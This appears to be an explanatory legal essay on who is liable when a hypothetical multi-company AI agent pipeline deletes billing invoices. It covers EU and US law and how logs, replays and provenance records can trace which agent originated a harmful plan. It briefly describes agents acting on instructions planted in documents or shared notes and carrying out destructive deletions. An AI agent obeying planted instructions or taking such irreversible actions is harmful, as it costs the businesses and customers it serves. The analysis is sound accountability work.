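Many lawyers would start with the deployer, the company that puts the system to work. The deployer decides what the pipeline can access. The billing department could have required a person's consent before each deletion, which would have helped wherever the plan came from. The deployer also benefits from the work, and its customers already know who it is. Employers answer for their employees on similar grounds, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) analyses agents as delegates of a principal. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats people who choose to rely on an agent separately from outsiders. Here, the department chose to rely on firm P's planner, and its customers are the outsiders.

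But a deployer can't retrain the model. If the planner proposes deletions in 30% of runs, every other department that uses it faces the same risk and has to discover it separately. The best argument for holding the developer of the originating model responsible is that it could fix the fault once for everybody, and will have more reason to do so if it has to pay. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* recommends adapting liability laws so that developers are responsible for the technology they profit from. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

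But a harmful plan can begin at a model that has no defect. The staff demanded matching totals by morning, and the department's reader had shown the planner which invoices caused the gap. Another model might have proposed the same plan. The rule also doesn't distinguish between agents that share a model. If firms P and E rent the same model from one AI company, that company is the developer whichever agent began the plan.

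The argument for blaming whoever had the last duty to check is that others rely on that check. Firm E can reasonably let its executor carry out approved plans because the department has promised to review them, and other companies take less care when they expect a check to work. But under this rule, a company could avoid liability by appointing no reviewer, or shift it to a clerk who has two minutes to read forty lines.

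Both problems are smaller if the law imposes the duty on the company. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that followed this rule would have to decide in advance who may reject a plan and how long they get to read it. If it gave the clerk too little time, the company would be responsible for the failure.

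The last option is to make all of the companies jointly liable. A victim can then collect the full sum from any one of them, and that company seeks contributions from the rest. This leaves the tracing to the companies, which hold the logs and wrote the contracts. A company also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the others. The drawback is that the company that is richest or easiest to sue may have to pay a bankrupt company's share. Someone still has to show that each company is liable at all.

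These views are compatible. The deployer could pay the victim at once and then recover money from a developer or a negligent checker. Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers choose between joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give that developer a strong reason to log every handoff. In the billing pipeline, the orchestrator is the department's own script, so the burden would probably fall on the department.

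### What the law requires in December 2026

Much of the law that would help an investigator is not yet in force, or has only just begun to apply.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
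| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for damage from defective products, including software | 9 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems keep automatic logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers share information and technical access | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

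The AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit checks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers have the same duty for the logs they control. The logging duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

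Six months could be too short a time to keep logs. If an agent wrote a harmful line in the shared notes in March and the planner acted on it in October, the log from March might already be gone. Article 12 also doesn't generally require a record of each agent's inputs. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Any other system could comply without leaving a way to tell which agent originated a harmful plan and which passed it on.

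The same regulation strengthened the duties between companies. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. Companies that break these duties can be fined. The access could help with a replay, though its stated purpose is compliance with the Act, not litigation.

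Closing monthly accounts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would probably not apply to the billing pipeline. That would change if the department used the pipeline to judge whether customers were creditworthy.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* records the duty to report serious incidents as in force since August 2026. The duty concerns high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear which systems the duty covers until then.

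The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), gives victims more help. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an agent sold earlier stays under the old rules. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms that software counts as a product.

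The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that an injured person needs only a plausible claim to ask a court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. According to Chambers and Partners' *Defective by Design*, the court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* adds that a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant has shown that they are likely but technical complexity makes them unduly difficult to prove. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

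When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly liable to the victim. It leaves the rules on how they divide the compensation among themselves to national law, as did the 2022 proposal (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). An outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce what the companies owe, so a supplier whose defective agent followed a planted instruction still owes the victim full compensation.

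But the directive would not help in the billing case, because the department's uncollected debts and its customers' missing refunds are lost money. It compensates natural persons only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business, and loss of data they don't use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to persons but not for lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive leaves claims in contract and negligence to national law, without the presumptions described above.

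The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the value chain. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

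US state laws on incident reports concern grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so deleted invoices wouldn't trigger a report. The reports go to the state rather than to victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. How well lawsuits can do this will depend largely on what claimants can prove.

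### Whether the victim needs to know the originator

In the easiest cases, victims don't need to know who originated a plan, and under joint liability only the companies do, when they divide the bill. A customer with a contract can sue the department and ignore the agents. Hugging Face could know that about 700 agents were OpenAI's without knowing which of them had begun the attack. For products sold from abroad, the directive ensures that a victim can always claim from a company within the EU, according to EUbusiness.

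Srinivasan takes the opposite view of pipelines that cross companies, where a claimant without records of the handoffs faces a "near-impossible task". This is a fair description of a customer's negligence claim against a supplier, because the customer has to show what the supplier did wrong and that it contributed to the loss. The victim also has to trace the plan if the department is bankrupt, if its contract excludes the loss, or if local law makes each company pay only its own share. Many American states have limited joint liability in this way. A victim can therefore avoid tracing the plan if they can reach one solvent company that is liable for the whole loss, but often can't otherwise.

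Companies nearly always need more detail. Suppose the customers' claims total €100,000, and the department pays them and then seeks contributions from firms P and E. A court might divide the sum by its own sense of fault, but the Shapley value shows how much the shares depend on the method. With the earlier rates and the planner as originator, the bill could be divided in two ways.

| What the calculation holds fixed for the executor | Firm P (planner) | Department (reviewer) | Firm E (executor) |
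|---|---|---|---|
| Its habit of obeying the plan | €83,000 | €17,000 | €0 |
| The deletion itself | €40,000 | €7,000 | €53,000 |

Firm E would argue for the first version and firm P for the second. Neither firm can settle the dispute from the logs, because it is about whether the executor should have been able to refuse. A contract that required the executor to refuse certain deletions would help more than another replay.

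Contracts can also make the inquiry pointless. If firm P's contract capped its liability at €12,000, the department could recover no more than that under the contract, even with clear proof that the plan originated with the planner. The directive similarly allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree in advance to give up recourse against that firm, even if the defect originated in that software.

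### What the logs prove when companies share a pipeline

Each company usually holds only part of the trace. Firm P has the planner's instructions and its calls to the model, firm E has the same records for the executor, and the department has whatever its script sent and received. A court may order disclosure, but a supplier may object that its logs contain trade secrets or other customers' data. The directive gives injured people a right to evidence, but a company seeking contribution has to rely on national procedure.

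The department can still establish a good deal from its own side. It doesn't need to see inside firm P to compare the summary it sent with the plan it got back. If *p* is the plan to delete invoices, *x*<sub>P</sub> everything the department sent to firm P and *y*<sub>P</sub> everything that came back, then

*p* ∈ *y*<sub>P</sub> and *p* ∉ *x*<sub>P</sub>

means that the deletion entered somewhere within firm P's service. The planner may have invented it, or read it on a web page, or taken it from another supplier's agent. Only firm P's records could show which. But that distinction matters less for deciding which company should answer than for deciding how to repair the planner. The department has to include everything it sent, including earlier months' messages if the planner remembers them.

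Firm P can reply that the department has an interest in the result and could have edited its copy, so two copies of each handoff are much better evidence than one. Firm P could return each plan with a signed receipt containing hashes of the text it received and the text it sent. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, and its instructions and outputs. Such a record would usually be enough to identify the company, although someone would still have to decide whether a reworded plan was the same plan.

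A language model's reading of the log is weaker evidence than the log itself. It can help lawyers decide where to look, but accuracy on other runs doesn't prove that it is right about this one. A court would want to see the passages the model relied on.

### What a replay proves

A replay shows what a pipeline tends to do, while a court usually has to decide what caused one particular loss. In many civil courts, the claimant has to show that its account is more likely than not. Suppose harm occurs with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> when a suspected cause is present and *p*<sub>0</sub> when the investigator removes it. If the cause was present and harm followed, the probability that the harm needed it is at least

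(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>.

This is greater than one half only if *p*<sub>1</sub> is more than twice *p*<sub>0</sub>. When someone claims that a chemical caused an illness, some American courts similarly ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk.

If the harm is a proposal to delete, the line about deletion in the shared notes easily passes this test, given the earlier rates of 90% with the line and 30% without it. If the rate without the line were 50%, the probability that the line was necessary would be between 44% and 56%, and a replay couldn't settle the question. At 60%, the range would be 33% to 44%, so the line would probably not have been necessary.

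These ranges assume the investigator knows the rates exactly. If 20 re-runs with the line produce 18 deletions and 20 without it produce 6, the true rates could be as low as 70% with the line and as high as 52% without it, which is far from a doubling. A company would need many more runs to rely on such a replay in court.

Firm P also controls the planner, so it can change the model, withdraw it or choose which results to show. The fairest arrangement would be for an independent expert to run the test on the original version, using a procedure both sides agreed on before seeing any results.

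If firm P says that night's log is false, 20 re-runs without a proposal to delete would give that claim some support by making it more plausible that someone altered the plan after it left the firm. But 20 re-runs could also miss a proposal that occurs only rarely.

### What a provenance record proves

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed a provenance record since a certain time, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with. If the department's software left a customer's email out of the record, the deletion would appear to have no outside source and firm P would look like the originator. The record would be more convincing if the software had produced it automatically on every run, before anyone knew there would be a dispute, and if an outsider had held the latest hash.

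A company may also prefer not to keep logs, since a court can penalise it for withholding them only if they exist. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by extending the presumption of a defect to products that lack logging required by law. From December 2027, this could make the AI Act's logging duties relevant in lawsuits over high-risk systems. For other pipelines, companies would have to require logs in their contracts and agree on a consequence if a supplier fails to produce them.

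### The billing claim

With reliable copies of the text at each boundary, the department can narrow its claim before it asks either supplier for internal records.

| What the records at the boundaries show | Where the plan entered | Strongest claim for contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The summary had no deletion, but firm P's plan did | Firm P's service | Against firm P |
| The summary already contained the deletion | The department, or a document it received | Against the document's author, if anyone can find them |
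| Firm P's plan was harmless, but the approved plan wasn't | The department's reviewer | None against firm P |
| The approved plan was harmless, but the executor deleted invoices | Firm E's service | Against firm E |
| Firm P moved invoices to a folder and the reviewer added a line emptying it | No single company | Weak against either supplier |

In the first row, the department may not recover everything, because its own reviewer approved the plan. In the second row, the department might still have a claim against firm P if the contract required the planner to ignore instructions found in documents. In the first three rows, it could have a claim against firm E only if firm E had agreed to check for disputed invoices or had seen a clear warning.

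In the last row, firm P can show that its line was sensible and reversible, and firm E can show that it emptied a folder as instructed. The department would probably bear most of the loss, because it designed the pipeline and was the only party that had seen both lines and knew what the folder was for.
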